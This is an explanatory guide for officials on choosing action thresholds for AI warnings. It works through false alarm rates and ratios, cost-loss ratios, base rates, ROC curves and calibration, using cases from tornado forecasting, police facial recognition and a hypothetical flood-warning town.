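# How officials should set action thresholds on AI warnings and recommendations

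## What an action threshold is and what can go wrong

An action threshold is the minimum strength of warning at which an official takes a specified action. For example, a river authority might evacuate a valley once the forecast crest reaches six metres, or a police force's cameras might alert officers when a passer-by's face looks enough like a wanted person's. Artificial intelligence (AI) systems now produce many such warnings, and some also recommend a response, but someone still has to choose the threshold. For a given detector, that choice determines how often officials act on false alarms and how often they are unprepared for a real event.

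Officials have to choose a threshold because evidence comes in degrees. In *Signal Detection Theory*, Landy gives the example of a person on a foggy night who thinks someone may be walking towards them. A sound like footsteps, a faint outline and a trace of perfume add up to a single number, the strength of the evidence. The number tends to be higher when someone is there, but it varies, and an empty street will sometimes produce a higher number than an occupied one. No value separates the two cases cleanly, so the observer has to pick a threshold and answer "yes" when the number is above it.

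A threshold is also specific to an action, and people can forget this. *Better Decisions through Science* (Swets, Dawes and Monahan, 2000) describes how this happened with early HIV tests. The first cut-offs for the antibody tests were used to screen donated blood, where a false positive wasted a pint of blood. Testers kept the same cut-offs when they began using the tests to tell people whether they had the virus. A false positive then meant that a healthy person was frightened and went for further tests.

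### Four outcomes, and two rates that sound alike

A yes-or-no warning can turn out in four ways. A hit is a warning followed by the event, and a miss is an event that came without a warning. A false alarm is a warning with no event, and a correct rejection is a case with neither a warning nor an event. The table shows all four for the American meteorologist John Finley's 1884 tornado forecasts, with counts from CAWCR's *Finley Tornados*, a page by Australian weather researchers on scoring forecasts.

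| | Tornado | No tornado | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Tornado forecast** | 28 hits | 72 false alarms | 100 |
| **No tornado forecast** | 23 misses | 2,680 correct rejections | 2,703 |
| **Total** | 51 | 2,752 | 2,803 |

The base rate is how often the event occurs among all the cases the system assesses, with or without a warning. Here it is 51 in 2,803, or 1.8%. The false alarm rate is the share of non-events that set off a warning, here 72 of 2,752, or 2.6%. The false alarm ratio is the share of warnings that turn out to be false, here 72 of 100, or 72%.

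The last two figures are based on the same 72 mistakes, divided by different totals. Finley's warnings were wrong almost three times in four, though an official who hears that a detector has a false alarm rate below 3% might reasonably suppose that its warnings are nearly always right. The two figures differ so much because tornadoes are rare. Even a small error rate across 2,752 cases without a tornado produces dozens of false alarms, and there were only 51 tornadoes that Finley could have correctly predicted.

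Overall accuracy is no better a guide. Finley's forecasts were correct 96.6% of the time. Always forecasting "no tornado" would have been correct 98.2% of the time, as a critic of his noticed, but would have missed all 51 tornadoes.

The two false alarm figures can differ widely even when both are low. POST, the UK Parliament's science and technology office, gave figures in 2026 for the live facial recognition cameras of London's Metropolitan Police. Of 2,077 alerts in 2024–25, 2,067 were true, so the false alarm ratio was about 0.5%. The false alarm rate was 0.0003%, because the cameras scanned more than three million faces, as the BBC reported in *'No arrests from false facial recognition alerts'*. Neither figure includes misses, here the wanted people who walked past without setting off an alert. True alerts also do not always lead to the action police intended. The 2,067 true alerts led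 to 962 arrests.

Even specialists mix up the names. Barnes, Gruntfest and colleagues (2007) gave 0.76 as the "false alarm rate" of American tornado warnings in 2003, but the figure was the false alarm ratio, the share of warnings that proved false. They later corrected the term. Anyone who sees either term in a vendor's brochure or an agency's report should check the denominator. EUMeTrain's training page for forecasters, *False Alarm Ratio (FAR), Post AGreement (PAG) and False alarm rate (F)*, also points out that a forecaster can lower the ratio by warning less often, at the risk of more misses, which the ratio does not count.

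### Moving the threshold and improving the detector

Signal detection theory is the branch of statistics and psychology that studies this trade-off. It grew out of radar operators' need in the Second World War to tell enemy aircraft from random noise on a screen. According to Acoustics Today (2021), Wesley Peterson and Ted Birdsall worked out the mathematics of ideal detection in the 1950s at the University of Michigan's Electronic Defense Group, and the psychologists Wilson Tanner, John Swets and David Green applied it to human perception.

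Swets and colleagues illustrate the central result with a hypothetical example in which doctors diagnose glaucoma, a disease that damages the optic nerve, from the fluid pressure in the eye alone. Readings below 10 always mean a healthy eye and readings above 40 always mean disease, but readings in between can come from either. A threshold of 10 catches virtually every case but wrongly flags a great many healthy people. At 20, the test catches 90% of the people with glaucoma and wrongly flags 50% of those without it. At 35, it flags hardly any healthy people but misses more than half of the sick. Raising the threshold within this range reduces false alarms but misses more cases, because the readings of healthy and diseased eyes overlap.

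Moving the threshold reduces either misses or false alarms, but increases the other. A detector that better separates the scores of events from those of non-events can reduce both. The usual measure of this separation is sensitivity (d′), expressed in standard deviations. In the standard model that Landy sets out, both sets of scores follow bell curves of equal width. If d′ is 2, a threshold halfway between the curves gives miss and false alarm rates of 16% each. Lowering the threshold by one standard deviation cuts the miss rate to about 2% but raises the false alarm rate to 50%. If d′ is 3, an official could keep the false alarm rate at 16% and miss only about 2% of events.

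The ROC curve (short for "receiver operating characteristic", a term from radar) plots the hit rate against the false alarm rate as the threshold moves from strict to lenient. An official who changes the threshold moves to a different point on the same curve. To raise the curve, and so get more hits at the same false alarm rate, the official needs better evidence, which doesn't have to come from a new machine. Swets and colleagues report a study in which general radiologists read mammograms a second time with a probability of cancer that a statistical rule had computed from a specialists' checklist. They became as accurate as specialists who had used the checklist.

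A complaint about too many false alarms can therefore have two different remedies. If the threshold is in the wrong place, officials can move it at no expense. If it is already in the right place, raising it will do more harm than good, and the money should go into improving the detector. The right place depends on the base rate and on how bad each kind of error is, which a short formula combines. Landy notes that these two factors often pull in opposite directions. For an airport baggage screener, a missed bomb is a catastrophe, which argues for a low threshold, but almost no bags contain bombs, which argues for a high one. Most events that officials want warning of are very rare, and Landy adds that people are poor at finding the best setting unaided in such cases.

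### Scores, probabilities, flags and recommendations

AI systems give officials evidence in several forms, and the form determines how much of the decision is left to the officials.

The least processed form of AI output is a numerical score. Facial recognition software compares two faces and gives a similarity score between 0 and 1, and some British police forces act on live matches of 0.6 or more. The score only ranks pairs of faces from less alike to more alike, so 0.6 does not mean a 60% chance that the two faces belong to the same person. At that setting, more than 99% of the Metropolitan Police's alerts were correct. Someone has to compare scores with past results to estimate how likely a match is to be correct.

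A probability measures how likely an event is. An official can check a forecast such as "a 30% chance that the river will overtop the levee tonight" against the record and use it directly, but must still decide what to do. The same 30% might justify moving patients out of a riverside hospital but not closing the car park next door, because the two decisions have different consequences.

A yes-or-no flag is a score to which someone has already applied a threshold. Landy's analysis shows that the best threshold depends on the value of each of the four outcomes, so any sensible threshold reflects those values. The official who receives the flag usually sees neither the values nor the score, and cannot tell whether the score barely passed the threshold or far exceeded it. British police systems, POST notes, disregard similarity scores below the threshold, and the live cameras automatically delete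 the images of people who do not match. An officer can in effect raise the threshold by demanding more evidence before acting on an alert, but cannot lower it for cases that never produced one.

A written assessment, such as a language model might produce from a day's intelligence reports, can include an explanation of the evidence and of what is missing, but it tends to be vague about how likely a threat is. One reader may take "a serious possibility" of an attack to mean a 10% chance, and another may take it to mean 50%.

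The last form is a recommended action, such as "evacuate the riverside districts by midnight". To turn a probability into that recommendation, a system needs some judgement that a needless evacuation would be less harmful than failing to evacuate before a flood. That judgement may come from a parameter an engineer set or from examples in the training data, or nobody may have chosen it deliberately. An official who accepts the recommendation accepts the judgement too. If the official also has the probability, they can at least ask whether the town's own view of those harms would support the same action.

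### Who sets the threshold and who bears the errors

The person who chooses a threshold seldom bears the consequences of its mistakes. The choice commonly falls to the system's vendor, the agency that uses it, or the operator on duty. In British policing, the agency and the operator both help set the threshold. According to the political news site PoliticsHome, Suffolk Police sets the threshold on its live cameras at 0.55 or above, but an authorising officer may consider a lower one where the case justifies it. The force gives the example of a search for suspects immediately after a terrorist attack. The rule is defensible because an attack changes both the base rate and the harm a miss could do.

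A dispute over another British system, which searches some 19 million custody photographs for a match to a suspect's image, shows how interests can conflict over where to set a threshold. *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, by Wilding and Boffey, draws on internal documents they obtained. In September 2024 police chiefs learned from a government-commissioned test that the software was more likely to suggest wrong matches for women, Black people and anyone aged 40 or under. The National Police Chiefs' Council ordered a higher threshold, which greatly reduced the disparity but also cut the share of searches that produced any possible match from 56% to 14%. Forces complained that they were getting fewer leads, and the council reversed the decision the following month.

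The fall from 56% to 14% is hard to interpret because it includes both good leads lost and bad leads avoided. The forces had a real interest in the lower setting. The Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of later tests reports that, at the setting police use, the software returned the right person in over 99% of searches when that person's photograph was in the database. It also stresses that a trained user and an investigating officer must both review every match. Those checks reduce the harm from false matches but do not eliminate it. POST records that the technology played a part in the wrongful arrest of an Asian man in January 2026. The forces that argued for the lower threshold received the extra leads, while the extra errors fell disproportionately on groups that had no part in the discussion.

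A false alarm can do harm even after somebody has recognised it as one. In October 2025 an AI gun detector at a high school in Baltimore County, Maryland, flagged a student's empty crisp packet as a possible firearm. Tsui and Sottile, in *Student handcuffed after Doritos bag mistaken for a gun*, reported that school safety officials quickly determined that there was no weapon. Armed police still came, handcuffed the student and searched him. Spokespeople for the vendor and the school district told The Banner, a Baltimore newspaper, that the technology had worked as intended. That may be a fair description of the detector alone, since a low threshold is acceptable when an alert only prompts a human to look again. Sending armed officers calls for a much higher threshold, but in this case the first alert seems to have been enough to trigger both the human check and the police response.

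Misses harm yet another group of people. In June 2025 an automated system at OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, flagged the account of a user in Canada for possible violent activity. Human reviewers found enough evidence to close the account but not to tell the police. The company's threshold for a referral was "credible and imminent planning", and the reviewers saw none, O'Leary (2026), its vice president of global policy, explained in a letter to the Canadian government. About eight months later, police allege, the user killed eight people and injured about 25 in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026).

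No public official had a say in setting that threshold. O'Leary wrote that the company had since made its criteria more flexible, and that it would have referred the account under the new ones. In September 2026 the province sued OpenAI for failing to notify the authorities (Moon, 2026, *OpenAI faces lawsuit from British Columbia over Tumbler Ridge shooting*). One miss, however terrible, does not prove that the threshold was too high, since a lower one would also have sent police to the homes of an unknown number of people who were never going to hurt anyone. It is still not possible to say whether the looser criteria strike a better balance. The company made more than 200 referrals to police in the third quarter of 2026, but it gave no baseline for comparison (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*). That figure is only the total of the top row of Finley's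 table. It does not separate hits from false alarms, and there are no figures for the bottom row.

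## Calculating the threshold from base rates and costs

An official should act on a warning when the expected cost of acting is lower than the expected cost of doing nothing. An expected cost is the sum of each possible cost multiplied by its probability, which is also the average cost per case when the same decision is faced many times. An official can calculate a threshold from this rule and a few estimates.

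Most of the calculations below concern an imaginary river town that must decide whether to evacuate each time a storm approaches. One storm in 100 floods the town, so the base rate is 1%. The council considers a miss (a flood with everyone still at home) 50 times as bad as a false alarm (an evacuation with no flood), and it assigns no loss to correct decisions. A later section covers how a council might arrive at a figure like 50. The town's AI system scores every storm, with a sensitivity (d′) of 2 standard deviations.

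### The break-even probability

Suppose the official knows the probability, p, that the coming storm will flood the town. Evacuating is a mistake if no flood comes, which has a probability of 1 − p. Staying is a mistake if the flood does come, which has a probability of p. Let F be the extra cost of a false alarm, meaning how much worse it is to evacuate than to stay when there is no flood. Let M be the extra cost of a miss, meaning how much worse it is to stay than to evacuate when there is one. The expected extra costs are then:

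- if the town evacuates: (1 − p) × F
- if the town stays: p × M

The two are equal when (1 − p) × F = p × M. Solving for p gives the action probability:

**p\* = F / (F + M)**

For the town, F is 1 and M is 50, so p* is 1/51, or just under 2%. The town should evacuate whenever the probability of a flood is higher than that. At exactly 1/51, evacuating and staying are equally bad. Of 51 storms with that probability of causing a flood, about one will cause one, so the town loses about 50 units whether it always evacuates (50 false alarms) or never does (one miss).

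The action probability, p*, depends only on the ratio of the two costs, so a change in that ratio can reverse a decision even when the risk stays the same. *Base Rates and Bayes' Theorem* (Vrieze, 2016), a set of lecture slides for psychology students, gives the example of a hospital deciding whether to admit a patient with a 1% risk of suicide. If a needless admission costs 100 units and a failure to admit costs 225, p* is 31%, so the hospital should not admit the patient. If the costs are 1 and 1,000, p* is 0.1%, so the hospital should admit the patient. Vrieze made up both sets of costs, and he asks his students whose costs should count and how to measure them.

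### The cost-loss ratio

Meteorologists use a version of the same rule called the cost-loss model. Allan Murphy, an American meteorologist, and David Richardson, of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, helped develop it. In this model, a user can pay a cost C for protection that prevents a loss L if bad weather arrives. If the probability of bad weather is p, protection is worth buying when the expected loss it prevents, p × L, is greater than C, so the user should act when p is greater than C/L, the cost-loss ratio.

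C/L and p* are the same number. The user pays C for protection whether or not the weather turns bad, so the extra cost of a false alarm is C. An unprotected user hit by bad weather loses L but has saved C, so the extra cost of a miss is L − C. Putting these into the formula for p* gives C / (C + L − C), which is C/L. For the town, C is 1 and L is 51.

The threshold is the cost of a false alarm divided by the sum of that cost and the extra cost of a miss. It is easy to divide by the extra cost of a miss alone. For the town, this mistake hardly matters, because it gives 1/50 instead of 1/51. But if the two errors were equally bad, it would give a threshold of 100% instead of 50%. L includes only the loss that the action would prevent. An evacuation saves lives but doesn't protect houses, so L should exclude damage to buildings.

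### Adding the base rate

Many detectors give a score instead of a probability. To use a score, the official needs its likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable that score is if a flood is coming than if it is not. Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating a probability on new evidence, is simplest in terms of odds. A probability of 1% is odds of 1 to 99, and the theorem multiplies those odds by the likelihood ratio:

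**odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio**

The odds before the evidence come from the base rate. The official should act when the odds after the evidence are higher than F/M, which is p* written as odds. Rearranging gives the threshold for the likelihood ratio:

**act when the likelihood ratio exceeds [(1 − base rate) / base rate] × [F / M]**

For the town this is 99 × 1/50, or 1.98. The town should evacuate when the score is at least about twice as likely before a flood as before a harmless storm. The two rules agree because a likelihood ratio of 1.98 turns odds of 1 to 99 into odds of 1 to 50, which is a probability of 1/51.

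The base rate appears in the second rule but not the first because a calibrated probability already includes it. A forecaster is calibrated if floods follow about 2% of the storms given a 2% chance of flooding, 10% of those given a 10% chance, and so on. This requires accounting for how rare floods are. An official who lowers a calibrated 5% because floods are rare has therefore counted the base rate twice. An official who treats a raw score as a probability makes the opposite mistake and leaves the base rate out. The next section covers whether the probabilities that AI systems give are calibrated.

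Vrieze illustrates the effect of the base rate with one test used in two clinics. The test flags 87.5% of the people who have a disorder and 10% of those who do not, so a positive result has a likelihood ratio of 8.75. A patient who tests positive has an 8% chance of having the disorder in a clinic where 1% of patients have it, and a 74% chance in a clinic where 25% do. If doctors treat at any probability above 50%, the same positive result justifies treatment only in the second clinic.

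### The town's threshold

The last step is to find the score at which the likelihood ratio is 1.98. If x is the number of standard deviations by which a score exceeds the average for harmless storms, the likelihood ratio in the standard bell-curve model is e^(d′x − d′²/2). With a d′ of 2, the ratio reaches 1.98 when x is 1.34.

About 74.5% of flood storms and 9.0% of harmless ones score higher than that. Out of 1,000 storms, ten cause floods. On average, the system warns of 7.45 of those ten, misses 2.55, and raises 89 false alarms. The table compares this result with the two policies the town could follow without a warning system.

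| Policy, over 1,000 storms | Misses | False alarms | Cost in units |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Never evacuate** | 10 | 0 | 500 |
| **Always evacuate** | 0 | 990 | 990 |
| **Evacuate at the best threshold** | 2.55 | 89 | 216.5 |

Evacuating before a real flood also costs something. If the council counted that cost as 1 unit and a missed flood as 51, to keep the difference at 50, all three totals would rise by 10 and the ranking would stay the same.

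The best threshold depends heavily on the base rate and the costs. The next table varies them one at a time for the same detector.

| Base rate | Miss cost ÷ false alarm cost | Likelihood-ratio threshold | Hit rate | False alarm rate | False alarm ratio | Cost per 1,000 storms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 50 | 19.98 | 30.9% | 0.6% | 95.3% | 41 |
| **1%** | **50** | **1.98** | **74.5%** | **9.0%** | **92.3%** | **216.5** |
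| 10% | 50 | 0.18 | 96.8% | 44.3% | 80.5% | 557 |
| 1% | 10 | 9.9 | 44.2% | 1.6% | 78.1% | 72 |
| 1% | 200 | 0.495 | 91.2% | 25.8% | 96.6% | 432 |

In the first three rows p* is just under 2%, but the score needed to reach it varies widely. If only one storm in 1,000 caused a flood, the town's best threshold would miss more than two-thirds of floods, even though each miss was 50 times as bad as a false alarm. If one storm in ten caused a flood, the town should evacuate for about half of all storms. A town that moves its detector to another river, or starts using it in a different season, therefore needs a new score threshold even if it weighs misses against false alarms as it did before.

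The inputs do not have to be exact. If the true cost ratio is 50 but the council sets its threshold as though it were 25, the cost rises from 216.5 to 234. If the council assumes 100, the cost rises to 237. Either way, an error of a factor of two adds less than 10%. An error of the same size in the base rate adds about as much, because the rule multiplies the base rate by the cost ratio.

### Why most warnings can be false

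At the town's best threshold, about 92% of warnings are false. Residents would evacuate about 96 times in 1,000 storms, and only seven or eight of those times would a flood follow. Many councils would conclude that the system was broken, or at least that the threshold was too low.

If the council raised the threshold until half of the warnings were true, the same detector would warn of only 18% of floods. The cost would rise from 216.5 units to about 410, and most of the benefit of having a warning system would be lost. When events are rare, misses are much worse than false alarms and the detector is imperfect, the rule produces a high false alarm ratio, so a high ratio is not evidence that the threshold was badly chosen. But the calculation assumes that people respond to the fiftieth false alarm as they did to the first, and officials sometimes set a higher threshold to keep the public's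 trust.

The false alarm ratio can also look acceptable when the threshold is too low, because it averages over strong and weak warnings, while changing the threshold adds or removes only the weakest ones. At the best threshold, the average warning has a 7.7% chance of being true, but the weakest has only a 2% chance. If the council lowered the threshold until half of all harmless storms set off an evacuation, the average warning would still have about a 2% chance of being true, roughly equal to p*, but the cost to the town would be about 500 units, no less than if it never evacuated.

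With a better detector (a d′ of 3) and a reset threshold, the town would get warning of 90% of floods, though 82% of the warnings would still be false. The cost would fall by 124 units per 1,000 storms, to about 92, and that saving is the most the town should pay for the improvement.

Counting correct decisions leads to a very different conclusion about the town's system, which makes about 92 mistakes in 1,000 storms at the best threshold, while never evacuating makes only 10. The psychologists Meehl and Rosen (1955) applied this standard to psychological tests in *Antecedent probability and the efficiency of psychometric signs, patterns, or cutting scores*. They argued that a test is efficient only if it leads to more correct decisions than the base rates alone would. They complained that base rates were "virtually never reported", which made most published tests impossible to judge. According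 to *Equating Inverse Probabilities in Implicit Personality Judgments*, they had also noticed colleagues confusing the chance that a patient with a condition shows a sign with the chance that a patient who shows the sign has the condition.

Meehl (1956), in *Wanted—A Good Cookbook*, gives the example of a test that identifies 80% of brain-damaged patients and wrongly flags 15% of the others, in a hospital where 10% of patients have brain damage. Of every 100 patients, it correctly flags 8 and wrongly flags 13 or 14, so a positive result is more likely to be wrong than right. In another example, a test detects 85% of psychotic patients and wrongly flags 15% of the rest, again with a base rate of 10%. It makes 15 mistakes per 100 patients, while calling everyone "not psychotic" would make 10. Vrieze's slides include a real case, a scale from the MMPI, a widely used personality questionnaire.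 Where the base rate was 45%, one cut-off classified 82% of people correctly, compared with 55% for always guessing the more common answer. At a base rate of 16%, the same cut-off classified 74% correctly, compared with 84% for guessing.

These results are a good argument against trusting a test because of its hit rate, but they do not show that such tests are useless. Meehl said in a footnote that his comparisons hold only if the two kinds of error are equally bad, and that anyone who can say how much worse one is than the other can include that ratio in the calculation. In his example of psychotic patients, the test is worth using if a miss is more than about 1.6 times as bad as a false alarm. For most warnings of floods, attacks or violent crimes, the ratio is surely higher.

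Meehl also described an outpatient clinic that had treated about 5,000 patients over eight years without a suicide. He doubted that its psychologists should spend much skilled time scoring tests for signs of suicide risk. He may well have been right, since the tests were weak and the base rate was close to zero. But a suicide is far worse than some hours of wasted testing, so deciding whether to test requires estimating how bad each outcome would be, not just counting errors.

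### The slope of the ROC curve

The same rule has a geometric form, which is useful when an agency has a detector's ROC curve but no model of its scores. Suppose the town lowers its threshold slightly. The hit rate rises a little, which saves M for each extra flood that it prepares for, and the false alarm rate also rises a little, which costs F for each extra needless evacuation. The change is worth making as long as

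**(rise in hit rate) / (rise in false alarm rate) > [(1 − base rate) / base rate] × [F / M]**

The left-hand side is the slope of the ROC curve. The curve is steep at the strict end, where lowering the threshold adds many hits and few false alarms, and it flattens as the threshold becomes more lenient. The town should keep lowering its threshold until the slope falls to 1.98. This is equivalent to the likelihood-ratio rule, because the slope at any point equals the likelihood ratio of the threshold score at that point.

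*Psychological Science Can Improve Diagnostic Decisions* (Swets, Dawes and Monahan, 2000) gives the best slope as the odds against the event multiplied by a ratio of values, and credits the general formula to 1954 work on signal detection. The ratio is the benefit of a correct rejection plus the cost of a false alarm, divided by the benefit of a hit plus the cost of a miss. An official who cannot put a figure on each of these four values can estimate the ratio directly. If it is twice as important to be right when severe weather is coming as when it is not, and the two cases are equally likely, the best slope is 1/2, which is a lenient threshold.

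Meehl used the slope condition, with equal costs, to show that a seemingly obvious improvement to an index for schizophrenia could increase the number of errors. The new version detects an extra 20% of schizophrenic patients and wrongly flags an extra 5% of the others, so the slope is 20/5, or 4. In a clinic where a tenth of the patients are schizophrenic, the odds against schizophrenia are 9 to 1, so the slope would have to be more than 9 for the change to reduce errors. With unequal costs, the new version would be an improvement if a miss were more than 2.25 times as bad as a false alarm.

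Swets and colleagues used the same analysis to criticise the HIV blood tests of the 1980s, whose makers had published no reasons for the thresholds they chose. Two of the tests were equally accurate, but one caught 95% of infections with a false alarm rate of 17%, and the other caught 92% with a false alarm rate of 5%. Moving from the stricter threshold to the more lenient one adds 3 percentage points to the hit rate and 12 to the false alarm rate, a slope of 0.25. Among low-risk blood donors, of whom about 30 in 100,000 carried the virus, the move would be worthwhile only if a miss were more than 13,000 times as bad as a false alarm. Among visitors to methadone clinics, of whom 45,000 in 100,000 carried it, a miss would need to be only about five times as bad. Either threshold might have been right for some group, but the makers fixed one for each test and testers used it on everyone. Swets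 and colleagues calculated that, with costs held constant, the best slope would range from about 3,000 for the donors to nearly 1 for the clinic visitors.

The consequences could be serious for the people tested. In a company where about 0.3% of employees had HIV, an employee who was told they had the virus after testing positive on both a screening test and a more expensive confirmatory test had only a 13% chance of being infected.

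Where nobody sets a threshold, each operator has to choose one. In the 1970s the US Air Force took 149 metal specimens to 17 bases and asked 121 technicians to look for cracks with ultrasound and 133 to look with eddy currents (electric currents that a crack disturbs). The technicians' false alarm rates ranged from zero to nearly 100%. Some of the spread came from differences in skill, but Swets and colleagues concluded that no one controlled the technicians' thresholds. Wing inspectors face the same conflict as baggage screeners, since a missed crack can kill a planeload of passengers but a lenient threshold for reporting cracks would ground an unworkable number of sound aircraft.

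Swets (1992), in *The Science of Choosing the Right Decision Threshold in High-Stakes Diagnostics*, pointed out that decision analysis could already help people choose a threshold to suit their situation and purpose. Companies that forecast the weather for businesses had used the formula since the 1970s, but it was little known elsewhere. A drug company was offered software that would let doctors calculate a suitable threshold for its test, but did not take it.

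### When the event is extremely rare

Security agencies often look for people or acts far rarer than floods. Governments have used predictive algorithms to decide which air passengers to screen more closely or put on a watch list. Scurich (2022) notes that however accurate the algorithm is, some dangerous people will get the same scores as harmless people.

In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, Axelsson (2000) calculated how many alarms would be true for software that searches a computer network's activity logs for hackers. The base-rate fallacy is judging evidence without considering how rare the event is. He imagined a small office network that produces a million log entries a day and suffers two intrusions a day, each leaving traces in about ten entries. The base rate is then about 20 in a million, or 2 in 100,000.

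Even if the software detected every intrusion and had a false alarm rate of only 1 in 100,000, just 66% of its alarms would be true. Lowering the detection rate to 70% would reduce that share to 58%, but raising the false alarm rate to 1 in 1,000 while still detecting every intrusion would reduce it to about 2%. The false alarm rate therefore matters much more here than the detection rate.

Axelsson concluded that a useful detector would need a false alarm rate below about 1 in 100,000. He found that several detectors in published tests had rates ten to a thousand times too high, although a few came close to this limit. His network was hypothetical and the tests date from the 1990s, so they don't show how well current software performs. The arithmetic applies to any detector that looks for something equally rare.

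Axelsson based his standard on how staff would behave rather than on how bad each kind of error is. He assumed that one security officer would handle the alarms and would soon begin to ignore them if half or more were false. By the rule for p*, an alarm with a 2% chance of being true is worth checking if a missed intrusion is more than 49 times as bad as a wasted check, and a missed intrusion could easily be that bad. The officer's limited time is a stronger reason for a high standard. On Axelsson's figures, a false alarm rate of 1 in 1,000 means about 100 false alarms a day. At 15 minutes each, checking them would take 25 hours. When staff cannot look into every alarm, each false one takes time away from other work, and F should include the value of that lost work. Ignoring the alarms makes the system useless, as *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* observes.

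### Who gains most from a warning system

A council deciding whether to buy a warning system needs to know how much it would save. The usual measure in weather forecasting is relative economic value, which Richardson applied to the European Centre's forecasts. It compares the saving from the actual warnings with the saving from perfect ones:

**relative economic value = (cost without warnings − cost with warnings) / (cost without warnings − cost with perfect warnings)**

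Relative economic value is the saving from a warning system divided by the saving from perfect warnings. Both savings are measured against the cost of always acting or never acting, whichever is lower. A value of 1 means that the warnings are as good as perfect ones, and a value of zero means that they save nothing. For the town, never evacuating costs 500 units, the system reduces this to 216.5, and perfect warnings would reduce it to zero. The system's relative economic value is therefore 283.5/500, or 57%.

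The same detector would be worth more to some users than to others, even if they all faced the same storms and each chose the best threshold for its own costs. Costs in this table are per 1,000 storms, in multiples of the cost of one false alarm.

| Miss cost ÷ false alarm cost | C/L | Cheaper policy without warnings | Cost without warnings | Cost with warnings | Relative economic value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
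| 10 | 9.1% | Never act | 100 | 72 | 28% |
| 50 | 2.0% | Never act | 500 | 216.5 | 57% |
| 99 | 1.0% | Either | 990 | 314 | 68% |
| 200 | 0.5% | Always act | 990 | 432 | 56% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | Always act | 990 | 712 | 28% |

The value is highest for the user whose C/L is 1%, the same as the base rate. Without warnings, always acting and never acting cost this user the same, so the base rate doesn't favor either choice and any real evidence is useful. The value for this user is the hit rate minus the false alarm rate, here 84% minus 16%. A user with a much lower C/L should protect itself unless the score is unusually weak, and one with a much higher C/L should do so only if the score is unusually strong.

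Some users gain nothing from a forecaster who issues only yes-or-no warnings. In 1884, a tornado followed 28% of Finley's tornado warnings and 0.85% of his forecasts of no tornado. Anyone whose C/L was above 28% should have ignored his warnings, and anyone whose C/L was below 0.85% should have taken shelter even when he forecast no tornado. His forecasts were worth following for users between those limits, even though nearly three in four of his warnings were false alarms. For a user whose C/L equalled the base rate of 1.8%, they provided 52% of the value of perfect forecasts.

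A single threshold for everybody can therefore do harm. Suppose a hospital and a factory both follow the town's evacuation order. A miss is 200 times as bad as a false alarm for the hospital, and ten times as bad for the factory. The hospital would lose 599 units, compared with 432 if it set its own lower threshold. The factory would lose 114, compared with 100 if it ignored the warnings and never shut down. If the town also published a calibrated probability of a flood, each could compare it with its own C/L.

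## Turning AI output into a usable probability

The formula for p\* only works with a true probability. A town that should evacuate at 2% will evacuate too often if events the AI rates at 2% happen only 0.7% of the time, and errors of that size are common. Some systems produce scores that their makers never meant as probabilities. Others learned from data in which the event was much more common than it is where officials now use them. A chatbot may give a confident sentence with no number.

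### Checking calibration

A system is well calibrated if its stated probabilities match how often the events happen. To check this, an agency takes past cases that the AI did not learn from, groups them by the probability the AI gave, and counts how often the event followed in each group. The table shows the results for an imaginary flood system and 10,000 past storms on rivers like the town's.

| Stated probability | Average stated | Storms | Floods | Observed frequency |
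|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 2% | 0.5% | 8,000 | 8 | 0.1% |
| 2–5% | 3% | 1,300 | 13 | 1% |
| 5–20% | 10% | 500 | 20 | 4% |
| 20–50% | 30% | 150 | 24 | 16% |
| Over 50% | 80% | 50 | 35 | 70% |

A reliability diagram plots each row as a point, with the average stated probability along the bottom and the observed frequency up the side. The points for a calibrated system lie on the diagonal. All the points here lie below the diagonal, so this system overstates the risk at every level.

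Errors matter most near p\*, which is just under 2% for the town. If the council took the stated probabilities at face value, it would evacuate for all 1,300 storms in the 2–5% row. It would avoid 13 misses but order 1,287 needless evacuations, and at 50 units per miss the town would lose 637 units more than if it had stayed put. The council should instead find the stated probability that corresponds to an observed frequency of 2%, which is a little over 5% on these figures.

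Researchers often reduce the diagram to one number, the expected calibration error. This is the average gap between stated and observed probabilities, weighted by the number of cases in each group. A low value can hide large exaggerations. For the table it is only 1.1 percentage points, because most storms have a very low probability of flooding and even a threefold exaggeration adds only a point or two. A system that gave every storm a 1% chance would have no calibration error, but it would be useless because it would never distinguish a dangerous storm from a harmless one. An official should therefore ask for the diagram and look at the part near p\*.

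### Recalibrating on local data

Recalibration converts the AI's figures into the frequencies that local records support. The crudest way is to use the table directly and treat a stated 10% as 4%. Statisticians usually fit a curve instead. Chowdhury and Tanvir (2026), in *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage*, used two common methods, Platt scaling and isotonic regression, on software that flags attacks on computer networks. Platt scaling fits an S-shaped curve, which needs little data but assumes that the errors have a simple pattern. Isotonic regression fits a stepped line that never falls, which can follow almost any pattern but needs more data. Neither method puts a lower-scoring case above a higher-scoring one, so recalibration does not make a detector better at telling events from non-events.

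Chowdhury and Tanvir then set a threshold with the formula for p\*. They counted a missed attack as ten times as bad as a false alarm, which gives 1/11, or 9.1%. They also added a safety rule that analysts would investigate any alert with a probability between 45% and 55%, reasoning that such alerts are too uncertain to dismiss. The rule has no effect, because those alerts are already far above the 9.1% threshold. The decision whether to investigate is hardest for alerts near 9%, even though uncertainty about an attack is greatest at 50%.

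Recalibration holds only while new cases resemble the ones in the local records. *From Confidence Scores to Decision Consequences* (Bench, 2026) tested this with a model that detects atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, in pulse signals from wearable devices. Recalibrating on separate data cut the calibration error from 0.087 to 0.059. Bench then added random noise to the signals, as a poor sensor might, and the recalibrated probabilities became much less reliable. At a threshold of 50%, false alarms rose from 409 to 3,746 among the same 15,377 recordings. The noise was artificial, but a flood agency that replaces its river gauges could have the same problem. This is one reason to keep monitoring a system after it goes into use.

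Rare events also make recalibration slow. The 2–5% row contains only 13 floods, so the true frequency could plausibly be anywhere from 0.5% to 1.7%. That is still enough to show that the town shouldn't evacuate for a typical storm in that row, but it required records of 10,000 storms. A town with ten floods in 1,000 storms could not fill in the table, so it would have to pool its records with those of similar rivers.

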